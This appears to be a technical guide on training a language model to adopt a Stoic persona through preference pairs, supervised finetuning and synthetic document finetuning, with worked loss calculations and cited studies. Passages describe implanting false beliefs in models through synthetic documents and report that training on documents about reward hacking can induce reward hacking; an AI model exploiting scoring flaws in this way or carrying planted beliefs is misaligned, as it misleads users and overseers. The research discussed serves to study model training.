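Using a neutral evasion as the rejected answer trains against the instruct model's habit of surveying opinions, but it can't teach the model which opinion to hold, because a confident Epicurean answer would differ from the evasion as much as a Stoic one does. If too many pairs reject evasions, the model may also stop describing other schools fairly when a user wants a comparison.

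The opposing answer contains some doctrine, but too little. Aristotelians, Epicureans and most therapists would also advise against revenge, so a model could learn to prefer the chosen answer without adopting any specifically Stoic views.

The Aristotelian answer gives almost the same practical advice as the Stoic one, so the two differ most clearly on whether anger is right and why. It is also the hardest kind of rejected answer to write. If the writer misunderstands Aristotle, or puts a sound Stoic claim into the rejected answer, training will push the model away from the specification. The trainer also has to vary the questions, because if the Stoic answer always begins with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes", the model may learn only to say no.

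### How close the two answers should be

A hard negative is a rejected answer that is plausible but wrong. *DiARC* (2026) uses hard negatives for abstract puzzles, where many wrong solutions look reasonable but break the puzzle's rule, and reports that training on them improves reasoning. Using a neighbour's answer is similar, though ethical questions, unlike these puzzles, usually have no checkable solution.

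Researchers who train role-playing models tend to contrast better and worse attempts at the same character. *PersonaArena* (2026) pairs different models' role-plays of the same persona and keeps the pairs with the widest gaps in score. *DynSess* (2026) builds 6,000 pairs in which both versions continue the same conversation. For a Stoic model, each pair would contrast a good Stoic answer with a confused one. Training on these pairs could correct mistakes in doctrine that no rival school makes.

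Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested more directly how close the two answers in a pair should be. They scored each pair with this formula:

DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability difference + 1)

The reward margin is how much higher a separate scoring model rates the chosen answer than the rejected one, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other. The probability difference is the gap between the untrained model's log-likelihoods for the two answers. A pair with the same reward margin as another but five times the total distance gets about a fifth of the score. Across the experiments, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement after DPO.

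Training Llama 2 7B on pairs selected by the full formula raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 12.57 to 22.41 per cent. Selecting only the closest pairs and ignoring the reward margin raised it to just 14.81 per cent. Pairs that hardly differ give the model little to learn from, so a neighbour's answer should match the Stoic one in most respects but disagree clearly on the doctrine.

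Trainers should put effort into the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most, and that increasing the contrast between chosen and rejected answers helped largely because it improved the chosen ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a reason not to neglect the rejected answers either, since the mathematics of DPO allows them to dominate training. Both papers concern DPO in general. None of these experiments used a neighbouring philosophy as the rejected answer, so the case for doing so rests on analogy.

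I would start with neighbour answers for about half the pairs, divided among the four neighbours, and use evasions and default answers for most of the rest.

### When style gives the answer away

If the chosen answers in Stoic preference pairs come from an old translation of Seneca and the rejected ones come from a chatbot, much as *StoicLLM* did it, the model can learn to prefer the chosen answers just by changing its style. The Seneca translation has long sentences and no bullet points, while the chatbot's answers include sympathy and headings. Because the two differ in nearly every sentence, the model may never need to learn that virtue is the only good.

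Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar failure in safety training. They trained six models on pairs made from the same 10,000 prompts but with answers from different sources. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, the model wrote several answers and a scoring model picked the best and the worst. They then tried 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and counted how often each model gave a fully harmful one:

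| Model | GPT-4o answers chosen | Both answers from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 29% |

On the pairs with GPT-4o's answers, the training loss, which measures how badly the model separates chosen from rejected answers, fell almost to zero within a few steps, so training looked successful. A simple linear classifier could also tell the chosen and rejected answers apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned superficial differences between the sources instead of safety. Both versions scored about the same on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

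Huang and Goyal saw the same kind of failure outside safety. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one always came from a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, and the other from Mistral 7B. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.15 to 10.31 per cent, although it improved on another benchmark. The preferred answers contained more emojis, for example, and after training Llama used more of them too. When both answers came from Llama itself, its win rate rose instead, to 22.80 per cent.

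Open Character Training may have this problem too, since its chosen and rejected answers come from different models with different system prompts. *Icon²* (2025) warns that different system prompts can leave superficial traces in the answers even when the trainer removes the prompts from the data. These traces matter more when training a philosophy than when training a sarcastic character, where the goal is to change the model's manner.

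Matching the two answers in register, length and format may not be enough. Wang and colleagues tried matching average length, removing formatting marks, and keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. In one dataset, the harmful-answer rate was 51 per cent without these changes and 49, 60 and 53 per cent with each change, respectively. With 100 test prompts, differences of this size could be chance, but none of the changes came close to solving the problem. Wang and colleagues tested each change separately, so the results don't rule out a benefit from combining them.

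A stronger remedy is to have one model write both answers. The trainer can give it two system prompts that differ only in doctrine, keeping the instructions about tone and length the same. If the Stoic answer should draw on Seneca, the model can first restate his argument in modern prose. It can write both answers in his voice if the trained model should sound like him.

Revising an existing answer makes the two answers in a pair even more similar. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the model being trained writes an answer, and a reviser, usually a stronger model, improves it with as few changes as possible. The original serves as the rejected answer and the revision as the chosen one. For the example above, the trainer could start with the Aristotelian answer and have the reviser change only what a Stoic would dispute.

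Another way to stay within one model is to steer it. The model card for Luminous-Designs' *Qwen3.5-9B-Base-Orthodox-Interiority* describes 100 pairs built from a model's own answers to value conflicts. The steering vector has tradition, security and conformity at one end and self-direction and stimulation at the other. The card gives no test results, so it is not evidence that the method works.

Before training on the finished pairs, the trainer should check them with a classifier that uses only features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words like "the" and "but". If it picks the chosen answer in 90 per cent of pairs it wasn't trained on, style still distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The trainer wants a result near 50 per cent, which is chance. A classifier that uses every word should do better than chance, because doctrine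 affects word choice. Wang and colleagues got the safest models from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate seemed to contain too little of the intended lesson.

If the style check fails, the trainer can write some pairs in which the Stoic answer is conversational and the Aristotelian answer is solemn, so that a solemn style no longer predicts the chosen answer.

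### Covering the neglected doctrines

The surviving Roman texts contain little physics, so a random sample of passages from them will too. Huang and Goyal found that models learn a difference roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the pairs, so a doctrine that appears in 2 per cent of the pairs will probably have little effect.

A simple safeguard is a grid with one row for each statement in the specification and one column for each area of life, such as work, family, illness, money and politics. The trainer counts the pairs in each cell and writes more where the count is low. With twelve statements and Open Character Training's 50 prompts per statement, the set would have 600 prompts. Duties to strangers need particular attention because every model in *StoicLLM* did so poorly on the human community. Some prompts should put two commitments in conflict, for example by asking whether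 to leave a dying parent to help strangers after a flood.

The set also needs prompts that have nothing to do with Stoicism. A sarcastic character can be sarcastic about boiling an egg, but a Stoic model should just explain how to boil it. For these prompts, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one adds a lesson about virtue.

### Holding topics back for the test

If the test repeats the training questions in new words, it will mostly measure memory. Researchers who train many personas can keep some out of training. For example, *DynSess* trained on 2,000 personas and tested on 100 others. With a single viewpoint, the trainer has to hold back topics instead. The training data might, for instance, apply the Stoic doctrine of indifferents to money, health and careers but never to fame. If the trained model also treats fame as an indifferent, it has either generalized the doctrine or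 recalled that application from pretraining. Asking the original model the same question, with a good Stoic prompt, helps distinguish the two.

The trainer should choose the held-out topics before generating any data. Splitting the prompts at random afterwards doesn't work well, because a model that writes 45 prompts from five examples will produce many near-copies, which will end up in both the training and test sets. Writing the test questions separately, from different examples, is safer.

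Leaks can also come from the specification. If it uses a held-out topic such as fame as an example, the teacher will read that example every time it writes an answer and may repeat it in the data. Self-reflections are harder to control, because a student with no set topic can write about anything, including fame. The trainer should search all the generated text for the held-out topics and for long runs of words that also appear in test questions. A word search misses paraphrases, so a model should also compare each test question with the most similar training prompts.

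Famous passages make poor test questions even when they are absent from the training data, because the model has probably read them in pretraining. A model that completes a line from Epictetus may only be remembering it. It is better to ask whether to resent a colleague who takes credit for shared work, which requires the model to apply what Epictetus taught.

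## Supervised finetuning on characteristic text

Supervised finetuning (SFT) needs only example texts, with no rejected answers. The trainer can use an author's own writings, questions with answers that express the view, or synthetic documents that present the view as true or as the assistant's own. The training calculation is almost the same for all three, but the model learns different things from each.

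### What the loss rewards

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. In SFT it is the log-likelihood of the example with its sign reversed:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over the positions t that count

Here θ is the model's weights and xₜ is the token at position t. For a document, the loss normally includes every token. For a question-and-answer pair, trainers usually include only the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

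Suppose a training passage contains the sentence "The only real good is virtue". After "is", the model gives "virtue" a probability of 0.2, so the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The table shows the other probabilities, with all remaining tokens grouped together, and what happens after one training step.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| virtue | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| wisdom | 0.40 | 0.26 |
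| pleasure | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. With a step size of 1, the training step raises the score of "virtue" by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other token's score by that token's probability. The loss falls to about 0.84.

"Wisdom" loses more probability than "pleasure" only because the model gave it a higher probability to begin with. Yet a Stoic could accept "wisdom", which Stoics counted as a virtue, while "pleasure" is the Epicurean answer. In a real model the same weights affect every score, so the changes are less regular, but the loss still doesn't indicate which alternatives are mistakes.

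The loss also counts every token equally, whether or not the token matters to the doctrine, so most of the available improvement comes from style. Suppose ten tokens in a 200-token passage of Seneca distinguish his view from Aristotle's, and the loss starts at 3 per token. If the model learns his rhythm and vocabulary and cuts the loss on the other 190 tokens by 0.5 each, the total falls by 95. Predicting the ten doctrinal tokens perfectly would reduce it by only 30.

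### Raw writings

The easiest data to prepare is the author's or school's own writing, cut into pieces short enough for the model to process. A base model trained on it learns to continue text in the author's style but not to answer a user, so someone who wants Seneca's advice on losing a job has to write the opening of a letter and let the model finish it.

A blogger, Nottingham, finetuned Llama 3.1 70B on her own posts. She had only read samples, but she liked them and thought the model could give roughly her opinion on topics she had not yet considered. Her judgement is good evidence about the voice, but she had not yet run her planned test of whether the model could predict her views on such topics, so the opinions might be ones that Llama would have offered anyway.

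Enough raw text can also change an existing assistant. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared training on Wikipedia with training on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok models. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on each encyclopedia's versions of the same 52,304 political articles. Each copy made one pass through the text, about 165 million tokens for the 8B model, with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

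The researchers then had another model play a user who argued about a political proposition for five turns. Users of every political orientation argued both sides. For example, a right-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it extends the state's power, and a left-wing user might oppose it because it burdens workers. Model judges recorded whether the final reply accepted the user's argument. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, adjusted for other differences between the conversations.

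| Version | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Adapted to Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Adapted to Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the models' preference for left-wing users. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the result for the 8B model as a reversal, but −1.2 is too close to zero to establish one. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 5.7 points in the larger model, so comparing the Grokipedia version only with the original would overstate the effect of Grokipedia's content. The differences between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions, 14.4 and 8.5 points, are fairer estimates of that effect. A trainer who uses Stoic texts should likewise train a control model on similar texts without the doctrine.

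Training on the articles changed how the models responded in conversation, even though the articles contained no conversations. However, the test measured only whose arguments the models accepted, which is one part of a political worldview. All runs also used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The surviving writings of the ancient Stoics total far less than 165 million tokens, so a Stoic persona couldn't be trained on that much original text.

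### Question-and-answer pairs

Question-and-answer pairs train the view directly into the assistant's replies. The trainer puts each pair in the model's chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and computes the loss on the answer. The answers can be the chosen ones from a preference dataset, without the rejected ones.

This format suits an instruct model because it also gives the model practice in answering. A trainer can show the model how a Stoic would give a three-sentence answer to a question about losing a job, or how it should explain a spreadsheet formula without mentioning virtue.

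The weakness is that the model may express the view less strongly on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift was smaller on tests further from the training subject, although it still affected the gender-bias task. Training pairs about anger and money may therefore do little to change a model's answers about fate, so each doctrine needs its own questions.

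### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning works more like pretraining. The model trains on documents that mention or presuppose a belief, the way web pages mention facts in passing, and learns the belief without seeing an assistant state it. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as developed at Anthropic. The steps below apply it to an imaginary Stoic assistant called Arden.

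1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the belief is true. Here it would explain what Arden values, why, and how it treats the people who consult it.
2. Reduce the description to key facts. One might be that Arden advises people to refuse dishonest work even if they lose their jobs.
3. For each fact, have a language model list types of document that could naturally mention it, such as a product review, a newspaper interview or a discussion on a nursing forum.
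4. Expand each type into specific ideas. The forum discussion might begin with a nurse whose manager wants her to alter a patient's record.
5. Generate several documents from each idea.
6. Have the model criticise and revise each document to make it more realistic and consistent with the universe context.
7. Finetune on the documents as if they were more pretraining data, with a loss on every token.

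The revision step at first seemed to strengthen beliefs substantially. In June 2025 the researchers reported that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts were therefore inconsistent, and revision repaired them. After the bug was fixed, revision still helped, but less. A trainer with a small budget should check that the drafting model sees the full context before paying for revisions.

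Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents in their main experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also tested Llama 3.3 70B and other models. They planted false beliefs of varying plausibility. Some were about events, such as the claim that twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. They called others egregiously false, such as the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

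Each belief was tested in four ways. Two tests were multiple-choice, one on knowledge of the planted claim and one with the true and false versions as options. The third used open-ended questions. In the fourth and hardest, the model read full descriptions of the true and false worlds and had to reason about which was more likely.

The models adopted a wide range of the false claims but resisted the most egregious ones. On the hardest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Haiku, for example, applied the inverse cube law of gravity but rejected it on this test. Slocum and colleagues later found that the method often, but not always, implants beliefs that pass deeper tests.

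Stoic physics might be just as hard to instill. A model has been trained on a great deal of science that conflicts with a living, rational cosmos, so it might describe the cosmos that way in an essay but deny it when someone raises modern physics. "Virtue is the only good" doesn't contradict a measurement, but these experiments covered only factual claims, so they don't show whether an ethical claim is easier to plant.

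Instead of trying to persuade the model that Stoicism is true, the documents can describe an assistant that holds Stoic views, as the Arden documents do. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) gives some reason to expect this to work. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease reward hacking. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

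Training on documents can also prepare a model for later training. In Model Spec Midtraining, Anthropic trained models to understand the specification of their intended behaviour, and reports that they generalized better from the alignment training that followed. A Stoic model could likewise be trained first on documents about its specification, then on question-and-answer pairs that apply it.

### Documents against question-and-answer pairs

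The most direct comparison of the two formats for teaching a value concerns compassion towards animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on documents and another on question-and-answer pairs, with about 2,500 examples each. (The paper also gives the number of documents as 2,700 and 3,000 in other places.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types (including memos, research abstracts and news articles) and 7 styles of reasoning, which allows 112,000 combinations. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider, with no instructions to care about animals, and repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" across many subjects. For the pairs, one model played a user and asked about an animal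 picked at random from a list, and another gave a compassionate answer.

The test was ANIMA, a set of 26 questions that the researchers developed with the documents. In one, a farmer asks how to plan spraying 1,200 acres of corn for aphids and doesn't mention animal welfare. A model judge marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria are relevant, such as whether the model noticed large effects on animals that the user left out. The model trained on documents averaged 76.8 per cent, and the one trained on pairs averaged 40.4 per cent.

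The comparison is between two complete recipes, which differ in more than the format of the text. The document model learned from about 5.12 million tokens and the model trained on answers from 0.19 million, because the documents were long and the answers averaged only 74 tokens. Short training answers may also have taught the second model to reply briefly, which would lower its score on a test that rewards covering several considerations. Its score later rose to 51.7 per cent after training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, so a lack of compassion probably wasn't the only reason for its low first score. By then the documents' advantage had almost disappeared.

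Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. In a separate experiment, training on documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7 per cent, against 38.4 for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for documents by Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may produce better training data, but a judge that favours text resembling its own would produce the same result. They had not yet checked the judge against human experts.

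They also suggest that the document model may have been building real understanding, because the loss on unseen documents started higher than the loss on unseen answers but fell more steeply. This is weak evidence, since long reports and short answers differ in how predictable they are.

The paper also compares the model trained on animal documents with a control trained on documents about urban density, which were produced by a matched process. The animal-document model scored 55.7 per cent on ANIMA and the control scored 44.8 per cent, a reported gain of 11 percentage points. Because both models learned from documents, this comparison isolates the effect of the subject matter and is the better evidence that the animal content changed the model's answers. It can't show whether documents work better than pairs.

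The 11-point figure is from ANIMA, which is about animals, but it is easy to misread because it appears in a discussion of compassion towards humans. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but they did increase compassion towards humans on a separate set of 15 questions.

In another experiment, researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 5,400 documents each. One set promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The other also claimed that training an AI system to be a helpful and honest assistant gives it empathy for other species. The model trained on the second set was noticeably more compassionate. This supports writing documents that describe the assistant as a Stoic, not just documents that praise Stoicism.

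The animal documents consistently linked compassion to efficiency and innovation, and they would need different content to teach a philosophy. Stoic documents written the same way would report that Stoic employees earn more and sleep better. A model trained on them would learn that virtue is useful for getting other things, which is closer to modern self-help than to Stoicism. The animal documents also attributed invented findings to real institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, and a model may repeat such claims to users. Reviews and interviews about a fictional assistant avoid most of that risk.

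### Asserting a view or describing a scene

Anyone writing the documents or answers also has to decide how openly to state the view. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested ten features of writing about animals. For each feature they built 100 pairs of passages of about 140 characters, one with the feature and one without. They finetuned the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B separately on the 100 passages with the feature and the 100 without it, using five random seeds each time, which produced 200 models in total.

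They then gave each model 50 questions, each with two prepared answers that used almost the same vocabulary. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the same concern but reached a different conclusion. The preference score was the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer. A gain of 0.17 means the pro-welfare answer became about 19 per cent more probable per token, relative to the other.

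The table shows how far the presence of each feature changed the preference score.

| Feature present in the text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
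| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediate present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

First-person writing made no significant difference to either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, whereas training on a description of a scene teaches the model only the scene.

Their examples fit this explanation imperfectly. In one high-certainty passage, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft. In the paired low-certainty passage, preliminary data suggest that one might be. Neither passage takes a position on animal welfare, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama. The researchers acknowledge that the favourable answers in their test used slightly more declarative sentences and the others more concessions, so a model that had learned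 to write confidently could prefer the favourable answers for their style. The evidence for moral vocabulary is more convincing because it had a significant effect on both models, but its example pair changes the reason for the rescue, from a moral duty to a risk of contamination, as well as the words.

Before finetuning, Llama and Mistral both preferred the favourable answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Llama began with a preference score of 0.774, and most of its finetuned versions ended below that, including those trained on high-certainty passages, at 0.688. Assertive writing often just lowered the score less than other writing did. Moral vocabulary was an exception and raised Llama's score to 0.891. Most finetuned versions of Mistral stayed near or slightly above its starting score.

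In a Stoic dataset, it is sensible to state the judgement behind a character's behaviour as well as describe the scene. "He lost his estate and dined as usual" could describe a Stoic, a Cynic or a man in shock. "He dined as usual, because losing an estate does a person no real harm" gives the reason. The trainer should keep hedges where the specification is uncertain, or the model may learn to be confident about everything.

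### How failure shows

A model that has memorised its data can recite the Stoics without being able to apply their ideas. Memorisation is most likely with a small dataset and many passes through it. The usual sign is that loss keeps falling on the training passages but starts to rise on held-out ones. The trainer should keep the version from just before the rise. A direct test is to give the model the first 30 words of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. The trainer should also run this test on the original model, since it may have memorised the passage before finetuning.

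The loss on held-back passages can't show whether a model has learned the doctrine or only the period style. Brazilek and Dunn ran into this problem before they designed their 50 questions, when they measured how well the finetuned models predicted text about animal welfare. Both moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the differences nearly vanished when they rebuilt the pairs of passages to share more of the relevant words, which showed that the models had learned vocabulary. A model that predicts unseen letters by Seneca well may likewise have learned only his style.

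To expose this failure, another model can rewrite the answers in plain modern English before anyone grades them. If an answer about a lost promotion says only that fortune is fickle and the wise endure, little remains after rewriting. A sound answer still says that the promotion was worth having and that the person's happiness doesn't depend on it.

Loss of instruction-following is easier to see. The model may write an essay when asked for two sentences, continue the user's question instead of answering it, or answer and then invent the user's next message. The risk is greatest with raw writings and documents because they contain no conversation. The trainer can test the model before and after training on about 50 ordinary requests with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a list of exactly four items. If it does worse after training, the trainer can try lowering the learning rate,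 making fewer passes over the data, or mixing in ordinary instruction examples.

Training can also spread further than intended. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from these biases. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model also changed control beliefs, which should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its control beliefs, but the new facts did not always have much effect on related beliefs. A small model trained to be Stoic may therefore bring up virtue when asked about boiling eggs, while a larger one may give a Stoic answer about money but the usual assistant's answer about fame.

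## How contrastive preference methods work

Supervised finetuning on good answers can make bad answers more probable too. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) showed this by training OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. The log-likelihood of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and was sometimes higher.

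A chosen and a rejected answer to the same question usually share a subject, a format and many phrases, so training a model to predict one also makes it better at predicting the other. This happens even though each training step takes probability away from the tokens that the example doesn't use. Suppose a trainer finetunes a model on Stoic answers about dishonest business partners. The model learns that such answers are short and calm and recommend correcting the accounts. An Aristotelian answer that allows limited anger has all of these features, so it also becomes more probable.

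Unlike imitation, contrastive methods include a term in the loss that depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. DPO, ORPO and AlphaPO all use such a term, but they measure the difference in different ways.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn high scores from a separate reward model without moving too far from where it started. DPO needs no reward model. Its loss for one pair, with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, is:

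L = −log σ(β × [(log P(c) − log P_ref(c)) − (log P(r) − log P_ref(r))])

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and P_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The first inner bracket measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's log-likelihood, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. Subtracting the reference values keeps the answers' initial differences in log-likelihood from dominating the loss. For example, a 300-token answer starts with a much lower log-likelihood than a 50-token answer, regardless of which better reflects Stoicism.

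The formula comes from the same goal as the older method. Let s(y) be the score that a perfect reward model would give answer y. The model that earns the highest average score, minus β times its divergence from the reference, has this form:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the model:

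s(y) = β × (log P*(y) − log P_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people prefer c to r with probability σ(s(c) − s(r)), a standard rule called the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so Z cancels in the subtraction, leaving the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. Minimising the loss makes the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this rule. The loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the starting model because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, that constraint enters through the reference.

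A small β permits large changes in log-likelihood. To bring the loss down to about 0.08, β times the outer bracket has to reach 2.5. The chosen answer therefore has to gain 5 units of log-likelihood on the rejected one when β is 0.5, 25 when β is 0.1, and 250 when β is 0.01.

The size of each update also depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to the weights, contains the factor σ(−β × [outer bracket]). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.08 once the loss has fallen to 0.08, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could start producing unusable text.

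### How the loss can fall while the chosen answer gets less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Here is an example with β at 0.1, in which both answers start with a log-likelihood of −100:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the chosen answer | −100 | −105 |
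| Log-likelihood of the rejected answer | −100 | −130 |
| Chosen answer's gain on the rejected one | 0 | 25 |
| Gain multiplied by β | 0 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The loss is very low, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop likelihood displacement. It is common, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs.

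The lost probability has to go to other answers, which is harmless if they are paraphrases of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. As OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point in training, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

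Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and preferring one token to another moves the model's internal state in the direction of the first list minus the second. A simplified example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let the first number stand for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is as a reply, so that "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (0.5, 1). One step in that direction changes the scores of the three words like this:

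| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Never | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Training has raised the probability of "No" relative to "Never", as the pair required. But most of the disagreement that the two words share has cancelled out, and what remains raises the probability of "Yes" even more than that of "No".

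The same thing can happen with full answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma 2B's dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

This matters for a Stoic dataset because the best rejected answers closely resemble the chosen ones. Similar wording may not be the problem. When Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by edit distance, the ranking did not predict displacement. What did predict it was a score that they call CHES, which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers:

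CHES = (H_c · H_r) − (H_c · H_c)

H_c is the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen answer, H_r is the same for the rejected answer, and the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two lists of numbers point the same way. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement. Pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. By analogy, pairing a good Stoic answer with a slightly confused Stoic one may be riskier than pairing it with an Aristotelian answer that takes the opposite position on anger. Nobody seems to have tested this on philosophies, but a trainer can calculate the scores by running the model over the dataset once. The scores also rise when the rejected answer is longer, so Razin and colleagues filtered their data with a version that corrects for length.

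### Why trainers add a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. With a weight of 0.1, this extra term rises from 10 to 10.5 in the worked example, because the chosen answer's negative log-likelihood rose from 100 to 105. The total loss still falls slightly, from 10.69 to 10.58. It would fall further, to 10.08, if the chosen answer's log-likelihood stayed at −100 and the rejected answer's fell to −125, which gives the same DPO loss of 0.08. The extra term therefore favors making the rejected answer less likely without also making the chosen answer less likely.

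The effect of the likelihood term's weight depends on whether the code sums the log-likelihood over the answer's tokens or averages it. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.1 has a hundredth of the effect if the code averages instead of sums. Open Character Training includes a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1, so anyone copying the recipe should check the calculation as well as the weight.

In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. Keeping 5 per cent would leave someone with 600 Stoic pairs only 30 to train on. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate.

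Some displacement is harmless, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following without any remedy. If the chosen log-likelihood falls during persona training, the training may still have worked. The trainer can check by sampling new answers to the training questions and seeing whether they still express the view.

### Deriving ORPO

Hong and colleagues put the supervised loss and the contrast into one objective from the start. They also remove the reference, which means that they need another way to compare answers of different lengths. They use the average log-likelihood per token:

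Q(y) = exp((log P(y)) / m), where m is the number of tokens in y

Q is a typical probability per token. If a 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of −92, its Q is exp(−0.92), or about 0.4.

The next step is to turn Q into odds:

odds(y) = Q(y) / (1 − Q(y))

A Q of 0.4 gives odds of 0.67, and a Q of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5. Without the averaging, using odds would make almost no difference, because a whole answer's probability P is so small that 1 − P is nearly 1 and the odds nearly equal P.

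The penalty compares the two answers' odds, and ORPO adds it to the supervised loss with a weight λ:

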